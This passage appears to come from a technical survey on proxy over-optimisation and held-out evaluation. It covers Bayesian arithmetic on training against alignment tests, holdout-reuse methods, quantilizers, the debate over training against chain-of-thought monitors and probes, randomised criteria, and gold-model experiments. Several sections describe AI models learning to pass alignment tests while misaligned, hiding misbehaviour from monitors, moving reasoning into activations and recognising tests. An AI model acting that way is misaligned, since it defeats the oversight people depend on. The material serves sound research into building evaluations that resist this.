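Ten tests that share a blind spot do worse than a single test, because each extra test wrongly rejects a tenth of the remaining aligned systems while the misaligned systems in the blind spot still pass.

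Filtering also can't make up for a low base rate of aligned systems. In MacDermott's unfavourable case, 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test. A system that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### When training on the test pays

A published reply to MacDermott accepts Bayes' rule but points out that it applies to both strategies. In each case, the final odds that a system is aligned are the base odds times the likelihood ratio. Training on a test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, since misaligned systems learn to pass. It may also raise the base odds, since some systems that would have been misaligned become aligned. Training on the test gives better final odds whenever the second effect is larger.

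In MacDermott's example, the held-out test gives even odds. The base rate that training must reach to match this depends on how much of the test's value survives:

| Likelihood ratio after training on the test | Base rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 9 (undamaged) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 (useless) | 50% |
| 0.5 (misleading) | 67% |

A ratio below 1 means misaligned systems pass more often than aligned ones. One example in the reply is a test that rewards a system for confessing few mistakes. An honest system with minor faults will confess some of them, while a dishonest one will confess none.

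The break-even point is also higher when the developers give up better tests. If they hold out three independent tests and training on them would make all three useless, the base rate would have to rise from 10% to 98.8% for training to break even.

The reply describes one way that training on a test could raise the base rate that much. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake the test, so the pressure to pass shapes what it learns to pursue. If those aims persist as it becomes more capable, the finished system is aligned, even though by that stage any system could fake a pass. The reply also disputes the importance of the tiny change in weights. The effect of a small extra penalty depends on how strongly the other training objectives already favour passing or failing. The penalty changes little if they strongly favour either, but it could produce the circumvention that MacDermott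 describes if they barely favour one over the other.

Cost also matters because it limits how many runs a developer can try. In his example, each run has an 18% chance of passing, so a developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance of seeing all three fail. If the developer would then release one of the failures anyway, the base rate matters more than the quality of the test.

The reply shows that holding a test out doesn't always produce the better system, but it gives no evidence that training on a test would raise the base rate enough in practice. A developer who trains on a test also can no longer rely on that test to check whether the base rate rose enough.

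### Runs that succeed or fail together

MacDermott's 50% also assumes that the runs are independent, which critics doubted. Successive runs at one company come from the same researchers, use similar data and often differ only in a few settings. The ideas may also tend to succeed or fail together, depending on how hard alignment is.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first run passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But a failure is evidence that no idea works, so if the first run fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. Developers who keep going until something passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so overall only 10% of them end up with an aligned system, which is the figure MacDermott gave for training on the test.

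He agreed that the argument matters only if some ideas would work and others wouldn't, but thought this likely even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. The reply suggests that developers would make better use of the spare runs by learning from the failures which ideas to abandon than by simply drawing again from the same list.

### How a held-out measure wears out

Developers usually compare several training runs and keep the one with the highest held-out score, rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes. This is best-of-m optimisation over whole training runs, and it affects the held-out measure in the same way that best-of-n optimisation over outputs affects an approval model.

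In Gao and colleagues' bell-curve calculation, where quality and error both have variance 1, the highest-scoring of ten runs will score on average 2.18 points above the mean of all runs, but its true quality will be only 1.09 points above. With 100 runs, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. Selection is still worthwhile because the chosen run is better than average, but its score overstates its quality. Developers need a second measure, with different errors and no role in the choice, to find out how good the chosen run is.

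The wear is faster when each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare the two situations for machine-learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a hidden test set. If all k submissions are fixed in advance and the test set has n examples, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

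2k·e^(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 examples, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that ten scores are all within 1.7 percentage points of the truth. For 1,000 scores, the margin is only 2.3 points. The guarantee no longer holds once contestants use their scores to design the next submission. Under the scoring rule used by the competition site Kaggle, the error can then grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large.

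*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that shows how easily this happens. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on fresh data. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also correlated strongly enough and in the same direction in the held-out set, and used a vote of the 500 strongest to predict the label. The resulting classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, but was only 50% accurate on fresh data. Each check against the held-out set had revealed a little about its accidental patterns, and the vote combined this information.

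### Rationing what the measure reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a held-out set safely, which they call Thresholdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only ask for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. For each question, the algorithm does the following:

1. It compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set.
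2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which is slightly randomised, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst therefore uses up the held-out set mainly by overfitting. The number of questions that the algorithm can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout does lose some precision, since the threshold was 0.04 and a reported accuracy could be off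 by that much. The experiment also used less noise than the proof requires, so it supports the method in practice but isn't covered by the formal guarantee.

A second algorithm in the same work, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and limits the number of failures it will report. This rationing works because it reduces the number of different answer sequences to which an analyst could tailor the next attempt. With 100 unrestricted yes-or-no answers, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If at most three of the answers can be failures, there are only 166,751, so the analyst can't learn much about the held-out data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also returns only pass or fail, and allows a much wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout.

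The Ladder is a scoring method for competitions that uses similar reasoning. It announces a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a contestant can see only a limited number of improvements. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from ten submissions to 1,000 raises this bound by a factor of 1.4, while the √k of the ordinary scoring rule rises by a factor of ten. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). On real submissions to a Kaggle contest with little overfitting, withholding small improvements did little harm, as the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the official one.

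The protection weakens when one contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams at one company are in much the same position if they tune their systems against the same held-out judge and share their results.

For approval models, these methods guarantee only that a score on the held-out examples is close to the score the same judge would give on fresh examples. They don't detect bias in the judge itself, which only a judge with different errors can reveal. Releasing fewer scores may slow down developers who are unintentionally selecting for that bias, but these theorems don't quantify the effect.

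### Setting the amount of optimisation from held-out data

Developers can also use held-out data to judge how hard they can safely optimise. Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* starts from the quantilizer. A q-quantilizer takes a base distribution of ordinary options, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction q by proxy score. With q = 0.1, it picks from the highest-scoring tenth, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest score.

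A quantilizer guarantees that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour, so the average of any non-negative measure of harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. If ordinary behaviour causes a certain kind of accident once in 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 100, regardless of which behaviour the proxy scores highly.

The usual difficulty is choosing q. Gillen proposes deriving it from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the proxy's average error on ordinary cases. Developers can get such a bound by checking the proxy against data they did not use to build it. If the average error is at most ε under the base distribution, it is at most ε/q under the quantilizer. Developers then choose the q that gives the highest guaranteed value. Gillen credits Jessica Taylor with an earlier proof for this simple kind of bound.

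Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy's average error is at most 0.1.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10.0 | −7.33 |

The guaranteed value is highest when q is about 0.18. A more reliable proxy justifies more optimisation, so if developers could bring the average error down to 0.01, the best q would fall to about 0.026 and the guaranteed value would more than double, to 1.94.

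Gillen uses a more general bound, which measures how much probability the developers' model of people's values gives to the true values. The best policy is then often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also avoids the highest-scoring options because their value is too uncertain. Like the max-min method of Liu and colleagues, Gillen's method guards against the worst case the evidence allows, but it takes the crucial number from held-out data instead of trying several values.

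The proposal is supported only by toy examples, for which Gillen made up the bound. He notes that a bound from held-out data gives no information about situations that never occur in that data, and that people can supply data only for outcomes they can judge. He adds that the method would severely restrict what a system can do until its proxy is very good, and that a quantilizer might build a successor that optimises without limit.

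Commenters added that developers will always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation, and may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. Long plans are another problem, because a sequence of individually ordinary actions can be very unusual as a whole. Ten successive choices, each from the better half of the options, make up a plan from the top 0.1% if the choices are independent. Gillen hopes to handle this by limiting the whole plan rather than each step, but has not shown how to do so efficiently. Another commenter said that almost any restraint on optimisation, including the KL penalty, is the best response to some worst case. Developers therefore need to decide which worst case they fear.

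### Which measures to train on and which to reserve

By 2026, developers could check a model's behaviour in at least three places: its final output, its chain of thought and its internal activations, which researchers can read with small classifiers called probes. They disagreed about which of these to keep out of training. One side took a slogan from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who described training a model on the tools used to inspect how it reaches its outputs as "the most forbidden technique".

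In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued against a general ban on using internals in training. He points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals. Some things developers care about, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched, may be easier to specify through its internals. Nanda also doubts that the tools for reading internals are reliable enough yet to serve as a final check, in which case keeping them out of training protects less than it seems to.

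Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to have a held-out detector. If developers train on outputs, they can still look for problems earlier in the process, in the chain of thought and then in the internals. If they train on the internals and stop detecting the bad behaviour, the model may have learned to hide it, and they have no earlier stage left to check. Schoen also objected to where the burden of proof falls, arguing that in practice companies assume a useful training method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise.

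Nanda answered that "internals" covers many detectors, and that breaking one doesn't necessarily break the rest. If training defeats one probe, developers may be able to train a new one on the finished model. He is more worried about methods that retrain the probe every few steps, because they push the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further than Nanda. It recommends training on several varied proxies and reserving others, but suggests that with enough variety developers might safely train on all of them, because behaving well could be easier to learn than fooling every detector at once. Commenters objected that without a held-out measure nobody could tell whether the model had learned to behave well or to fool the detectors. The author replied that parents don't avoid teaching a child good behaviour just to keep a way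 of testing it, but admitted that the analogy is imperfect. A more substantial reply is that a model may not behave well in high-stakes situations if its training never included anything like them.

Suppose developers have three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, and they train on one and reserve two. Training makes the first test useless but raises the base rate of aligned systems from 10% to 30%. By the odds formula, a system that passes the other two tests then has a 97.2% chance of being aligned, compared with 98.8% if they had reserved all three. They also need an average of four runs to get a system that passes, instead of 13.6. Many developers would accept that exchange. But if learning to pass the first test also helps misaligned systems pass the other two, so that their ratios fall to 3, the chance of alignment drops to 79%.

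Both sides therefore depend on how closely the errors of the training measures and the reserved measures are related. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, an essay from mid-2026, allows training on any proxy as long as measures uncorrelated with it remain for validation. It credits this condition to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who adds that developers should not train on anything remotely similar to the reserved measures. The essay distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Two measures may share blind spots from the start, or optimising one may degrade the other. A developer could check for shared blind spots before training, but the degradation may appear only during training.

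For these reasons, the essay favours training on probes over training on monitors that read the chain of thought. Developers can keep some probes out of training that use different data or different layers of the network. But if a model moves its bad reasoning out of the written text and into its activations, every monitor that reads the text will miss it. In experiments on training against monitors, some models became honest and others learned to hide their misbehaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can also make the chain of thought less revealing.

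Another proposal in the debate is to divide measures by how much optimisation pressure each can withstand. Developers would train on almost none of them unless they had many that were only weakly correlated. They would use some to compare training methods, which makes those measures unreliable more slowly than training on them does, and keep the best ones to warn them if their other efforts fail. The formula supports reserving the best measures, because when training makes a test useless, the odds are divided by that test's likelihood ratio. If the other tests are unaffected, training on a test with a ratio of 2 can at most halve the odds, whereas training on a test with a ratio of 9 can divide them by nine.

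Any such division also requires developers to know what they have trained on. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily apply training pressure by accident to properties they meant to hold out, which may make their evaluations badly misleading. It gives the example of training on scenarios that resemble those in a held-out test, which may teach a model to recognise when it is being tested.

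## Theory: choosing criteria at random

Developers could use every measure they have, rather than reserving some, and choose at random which ones count each time, so that a policy cannot specialise in a few.

### Four ways to make a metric harder to game

David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart failures, later turned to remedies. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, considers mainly schools, companies and public bodies. He discusses four strategies against gaming, each with its own costs:

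- Secrecy hides the metric from the people it measures, as with exam questions. It works only if they understand the goal, since students who don't know the subject of a test cannot study for it. It also wears off as people work out what earns rewards, so Manheim prefers secret metrics that evaluators use once and then replace.
- Randomisation leaves part of the metric to chance, such as the weights of its components. Gaming any one component then pays less. But random weights fit the real goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may find the system unfair or too confusing to motivate them.
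- Diversification adds more measures. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them reduces the pressure to drop them. Extra measures fail if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more subjects does not help if students cheat on every test.
- Settling details afterwards means choosing the metric once the results are in, so that evaluators can ignore any measure that someone has gamed. This delays feedback and invites favouritism. Manheim suggests allowing evaluators only to drop or reweight items on a list that everyone knows in advance.

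The strategies can work together. For example, evaluators can set the final weights with a lottery they specified beforehand, which avoids suspicion of favouritism. Manheim does not estimate how much any of the strategies helps.

### When hidden weights make an agent spread effort

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the case for unpredictability to Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. The economists consider this argument incomplete, because people who dislike risk also dislike being paid by lottery. They built a model to weigh this drawback against the benefit.

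An employer hires a worker for two tasks and wants effort on both. The worker finds one task λ times as hard as the other, and only the worker knows which. If e is the effort on the easier task and h the effort on the harder one, the worker's cost of effort is ½(e + λh)². The employer has a noisy measure of performance on each task and pays in proportion to the two measures.

If the employer publishes equal pay rates, the worker does only the easier task. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would make the worker willing to do both, but the employer doesn't know which task the worker finds harder. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because the contract that pays more for task 2 suits workers who find task 2 hard but is even more attractive to those who find it easy, who would then do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts of this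 kind can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

Now suppose the employer commits to a coin toss, and the worker learns the result only after choosing how to work. One task earns β per unit of measured performance and the other earns wβ, where w is less than 1. A worker who neglects one task risks a low payment and can insure against it by working on both. If w is below 1/λ and the worker dislikes risk enough, both tasks get some effort, and the gap between them is

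e − h = log[ (λ − w)/(1 − wλ) ] / [ rβ(1 − w) ]

where r measures how strongly the worker dislikes risk. The table gives the efforts when λ = 1.2, β = 1 and w = 0, so that the coin toss decides which single task earns anything.

| Dislike of risk, r | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The employer has to compensate the worker for the risk from the coin toss and the risk from noise in the measures. In the r = 1 row, compensation for the coin toss is only about 2% of the worker's expected performance pay, because the worker has already reduced that risk by balancing effort. For the same total effort, basing pay on one task instead of weighting both equally doubles the compensation for noise if the errors in the two measures are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the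 increase is only 11%, because averaging removes little of the error when most of it is shared.

The coin toss is never worthwhile if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or if the worker finds both equally easy. Nor is it worthwhile if the worker doesn't mind risk enough to balance effort, or if the employer cares less about balance than the worker cares about avoiding the harder task. For an employer who values balance highly enough, it beats every published contract in three situations:

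- The worker only slightly prefers one task.
- The worker strongly dislikes risk and the measures are precise.
- The errors are so small or so highly correlated that averaging them gains little.

When the model is extended to any number of tasks, choosing fewer tasks to reward has the same kind of effect as lowering w. The worker spreads effort more evenly across tasks but is exposed to more noise.

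### An optimiser that sees many draws

The first row of the table applies to ordinary reinforcement learning. A worker with r = 0 cares only about average pay and ignores the coin toss. Reinforcement learning likewise maximises average reward.

Suppose a pool contains N criteria, and sᵢ(y) is the score of output y on criterion i. If the developer draws one criterion J, with every criterion equally likely, the expected score is

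E[ s_J(y) ] = [ s₁(y) + … + s_N(y) ] / N

which is the average over the pool. Drawing k criteria and averaging their scores gives the same expected value, because each criterion has the same chance, k/N, of being among them. If some criteria are more likely to come up than others, the result is a weighted average. The same holds for gradients, so a policy that trains through many draws is optimising the pool average with noise added.

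Drawing criteria at random therefore has the same weaknesses as averaging them. Having a language model write new criteria for every prompt doesn't avoid these weaknesses, because the policy then optimises the average over the criteria that model tends to write.

The rule for combining the drawn scores can change the training objective. Suppose an output receives a reward only if it meets all five criteria drawn from a pool of 50. An output that meets 49 of the 50 receives the reward 90% of the time, one that meets 45 receives it 58% of the time, and one that meets 25 receives it 2.5% of the time. Fixing the last fault raises the expected reward by 10 percentage points, compared with two if the five scores are averaged. Requiring all five gives a stronger incentive to meet every criterion, but the expected reward is still a fixed function of the output, and a policy can learn to maximise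 it.

Optimising a policy heavily against a single randomly drawn proxy can do harm. In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose the developer draws one of the ten independent proxies for each prompt and uses it to choose among 100 answers. The expected quality is then 1.77 standard deviations above average, the same as with one fixed proxy, compared with 2.39 when all ten are averaged. Each answer is still chosen using only one proxy, and drawing a different one for the next prompt does not correct that choice.

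### Catching a rare flaw

Drawing criteria at random is more useful for detecting a flaw. Suppose only one of 50 criteria exposes a system's flaw, and each evaluation draws five of the 50. Each evaluation then has a 10% chance of including that criterion. The chance that 20 independent evaluations all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance that at least one detects the flaw is 88%. Raising that to 99% takes 44 evaluations.

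If the evaluator instead picks five criteria at random once and keeps them, the chance stays at 10% however often the evaluator repeats the test. Repetition helps only if the evaluator redraws the criteria each time. Even then it doesn't save work overall, because twenty evaluations take 100 checks, whereas a single evaluation that uses the whole pool takes 50 and is certain to find the flaw.

These figures assume that the flaw appears in every output. If it appears in one output in ten, and each evaluation examines one output, the chance of catching it falls to 1% per evaluation and 18% over 20 evaluations. If no criterion in the pool exposes the flaw, no number of evaluations will catch it, and training will never penalise it.

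Detecting a flaw also doesn't mean that training will remove it. Suppose each criterion gives a score from 0 to 1. The flaw lowers the score by a full point on the criterion that exposes it but raises it by 0.03 on each of the other 49, perhaps because the judge gives higher scores to a confident tone. The pool average then rises by (49 × 0.03 − 1)/50, or about 0.009, so training reinforces the flaw even though the exposing criterion appears in a tenth of draws. A developer who discards any system that fails a single check would reject this one 88% of the time after 20 evaluations.

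### A game between an evaluator and a developer

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues examine how random tests affect a developer who plans ahead. The paper is best treated as a preprint. Its footer names the NeurIPS 2026 conference, but its acceptance is unconfirmed and it still contains the checklist instructions that authors are supposed to delete.

Let F be the set of all tasks that matter to society and |F| their number. Each task has a social relevance, such as the probability that a user needs it, and these probabilities add up to 1. A model's value to society is its average score over F, weighted by relevance. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, for example from private safety tests. The game has three steps:

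1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer chooses whichever model scores best on them, regardless of other tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that unless the evaluator knows every task, the remaining tasks could make this the wrong model for society. Their proof adds one very important task on which a different model does best. This doesn't mean that a published set always fails, because the skills it tests may carry over to other tasks.

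Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a set that it keeps hidden. The developer's best choice is the model with the highest expected score, given the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator might hold. Every task that the developer thinks might come up now carries some weight, even if the evaluator has never heard of it. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

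4B × (distance between the developer's beliefs and social relevance)

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when nothing has a positive probability in both. If 100 tasks are equally relevant and the developer expects a draw from only 90 of them, each equally likely, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B.

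The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. A tighter argument halves the constant. Under the developer's beliefs, the chosen model is at least as good as the socially best one, so any loss must come from the gap between beliefs and relevance. That loss is at most B times the sum of the absolute differences between the two, or 2B times the distance.

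Most of the benefit in this game comes from secrecy rather than the random draw. If the evaluator scored the model on the whole hidden set, the developer would expect each model to get the same score as with a single draw, and so would make the same choice. A developer who knows which tasks the evaluator holds has no reason to prepare for anything else, with or without a draw. The draw becomes important when the evaluator repeats the test, because each test then reveals fewer tasks than scoring on the whole set would.

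### What repeated draws reveal

In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws k tasks each round and the developer sees them afterwards. After t rounds, the developer has observed m = kt tasks. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer knows every task in F, starts with beliefs that match social relevance exactly, and updates them by Bayes' rule. The developer's beliefs are then a mixture, with a share of m/(m + |F|) based on the tasks observed and the rest on the starting beliefs. The distance from social relevance can't exceed that share, so the loss is at most

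4Bm/(m + |F|)

This bound also stops being informative once m reaches a third of |F|, because 4m then equals m + |F| and the bound equals B, the largest possible loss. With 400 tasks, that happens at the 134th observation. As m grows further, the bound approaches 4B. With the tighter constant of 2, the bound remains informative until m equals |F|.

The result also depends on how firmly the developer holds the starting beliefs. The proof gives them as much weight as |F| observations, but the theorem as stated gives them the weight of one. With a weight of one, the share would be m/(m + 1), and the bound would be uninformative after a single observed task. A developer who readily believes that the future will resemble past tests will specialise much sooner than the formula suggests.

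Drawing few tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisy. If the evaluator holds n tasks and a model's scores on them have variance σ², the average over k drawn tasks has variance

(σ²/k) × (n − k)/(n − 1)

The table assumes 400 tasks, of which the evaluator holds 90, and a standard deviation of 20 points in a model's scores across tasks.

| Tasks drawn per round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until the bound reaches B |
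|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 134 |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 27 |
| 10 | 6.0 points | 14 |
| 32 | 2.9 points | 5 |

A leaderboard with a standard error of 20 points would help little in choosing between similar models. One that draws 32 tasks a week is much more precise, but its guarantee lasts only about a month.

### A simulation, and the remedy of adding tasks

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They fitted a statistical model that explains 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions in terms of eight underlying skills. The simulation used 400 of these questions as tasks. The evaluator knew only the 90 that required none of four hidden skills. A simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the eight skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another.

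When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the hidden skills, and publishing more tasks didn't help. When the evaluator kept its draw of tasks hidden, a developer who knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks came close to the best result for society. The benefit was smaller when the developer knew about fewer skills. The loss grew steadily over 200 rounds, and faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round.

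The simulation shows that the mechanism works with a realistic structure of skills when its assumptions hold. It does not test whether real developers behave this way. Truong and colleagues did not train any language models, and they programmed the simulated developer to respond to its beliefs as it should under the theory.

Truong and colleagues address the leak by continually changing the pool. In each round, the evaluator finds a gap in its coverage and moves a fraction c of its testing towards the missing kind of task. The developer still learns what the evaluator tests, but this does less harm as the tests come to resemble what society needs. In the simulation, the loss rose at first and later fell, and it fell further when c was larger. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

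The theoretical guarantee for the remedy is weaker. The part of the bound that reflects the evaluator's initial bias is multiplied by 1 − c each round, so with c = 0.1 it halves in about seven rounds. But another part, which comes from the randomness in which gaps the evaluator finds, doesn't shrink with time. In the case Truong and colleagues plotted, this part was about 0.4, though the simulated loss stayed below the bound. They also derived a formula for the best number of tasks to draw, which gives about 10 tasks at c = 0.01 and 12 at c = 0.1. In the simulation, total cost was lowest at 3 and 34 tasks respectively, though they note that at c = 0.1 a wide range of choices did almost equally well.

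Finding the gaps is the hardest part in practice. Truong and colleagues suggest using users' failure reports, audits of coverage by language or type of reasoning, and checks on whether rankings change with the choice of tasks. Users rarely complain about flaws they like, so their reports can miss the errors that an approval model has learned from people. Adding tasks also takes effort. HELM, a public benchmark suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Hidden tests are also harder for outsiders to audit.

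The game has only one developer. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models several developers competing for places on a leaderboard, where each can raise its score through work specific to the benchmark.

### Anticipating a draw and reacting to one

In these models, the worker balances effort before the coin toss, and the developer prepares for tasks that might come up. Gradient training involves no such planning. Each update makes outputs more likely if they scored well on the criteria drawn for that update. A criterion has no effect on the policy's weights until it is drawn, and criteria outside the pool are never drawn. Ordinary training therefore has no counterpart to Truong and colleagues' most attractive result, that a hidden draw can encourage work on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

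Training also involves far more draws than a benchmark. If each step uses five criteria from a pool of 50, each criterion is drawn about 100 times in 1,000 steps. The chance that a particular criterion is still unused after 100 steps is less than 1 in 30,000, so the policy is soon training on the whole pool. If the developer instead keeps the same five criteria for thousands of steps before drawing again, the policy can specialise in each set in turn.

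Unpredictable tests can still influence the people who run the training. A team that doesn't know how an outside evaluator will test its model has a reason to collect more varied data and check more skills. The effect on a policy that can reason about its graders is less clear. It might avoid a shortcut because it can't tell which checks apply, but training will reinforce that caution only if it raises the average score over the pool. The noise from random draws may also change which policy training finds, even though the target is the same. Later sections cover experiments that bear on that possibility by dropping rubric criteria during training.

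Developers can also choose at random which criteria to train on and which to reserve. If they split a pool of 50 criteria into two random halves, and only one criterion exposes a given flaw, that criterion has a 50% chance of being reserved. If it is reserved, training puts no direct pressure on the policy to get round it, and a final check against all the reserved criteria will include it.

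## Experiments with a simulated human judge

Over-optimisation shows up as small differences in average quality at many levels of optimisation, so measuring it with human raters takes a very large number of ratings. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these ratings by using a large approval model in place of people. Many later experiments adapted their design.

### The gold-model design

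The large model, which they call the gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter approval model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The experiment has four steps:

1. A policy writes pairs of answers to prompts, and the gold model scores them. The answer with the higher gold score always counts as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and set aside a tenth of them for testing.
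2. Smaller approval models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from these comparisons. They are the proxies.
3. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimises a policy against one proxy.
4. The gold model scores the policy's new outputs, and this gold score counts as their true quality.

In one example of what happens as n grows, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

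| n | Answer the proxy chose | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score is correct, but with a hundred, it is a wrong answer with a much higher proxy score. Results for a single prompt are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

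### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues express the average gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting policy's average set to zero. The coefficient α sets the gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves further away. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues argue that regressional Goodhart failure makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score, and that extremal Goodhart failure accounts for most of β.

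Under the formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. With either method, a policy optimised past the point where the score returns to zero is worse than one with no optimisation.

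If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score reaches its peak of 1 at 4 nats, or about 150 samples. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The better proxy allows nearly ten times as many samples before the gold score starts to fall, but it raises the peak score by only a quarter.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold scores well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has a known defect, an infinite slope at d = 0, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores.

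### How the coefficients change

Larger proxies are harder to over-optimise. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. α also changed smoothly with size in best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size, so the proxies there differed only in how fast their gains shrank.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data lowered the loss much less than adding new data. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

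Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This suggests that a larger policy doesn't exploit a proxy any faster, but the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately deceive its judge.

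The curve also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels raise the gold score. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement-learning run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is β·d·log k higher than with a single proxy. With four stages, the gain is 1.39·β·d. Fresh labels offset the losses from β but don't change α. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages become too short. Taken literally, it would let the gold score rise without limit as developers add stages.

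### Five proxies instead of one

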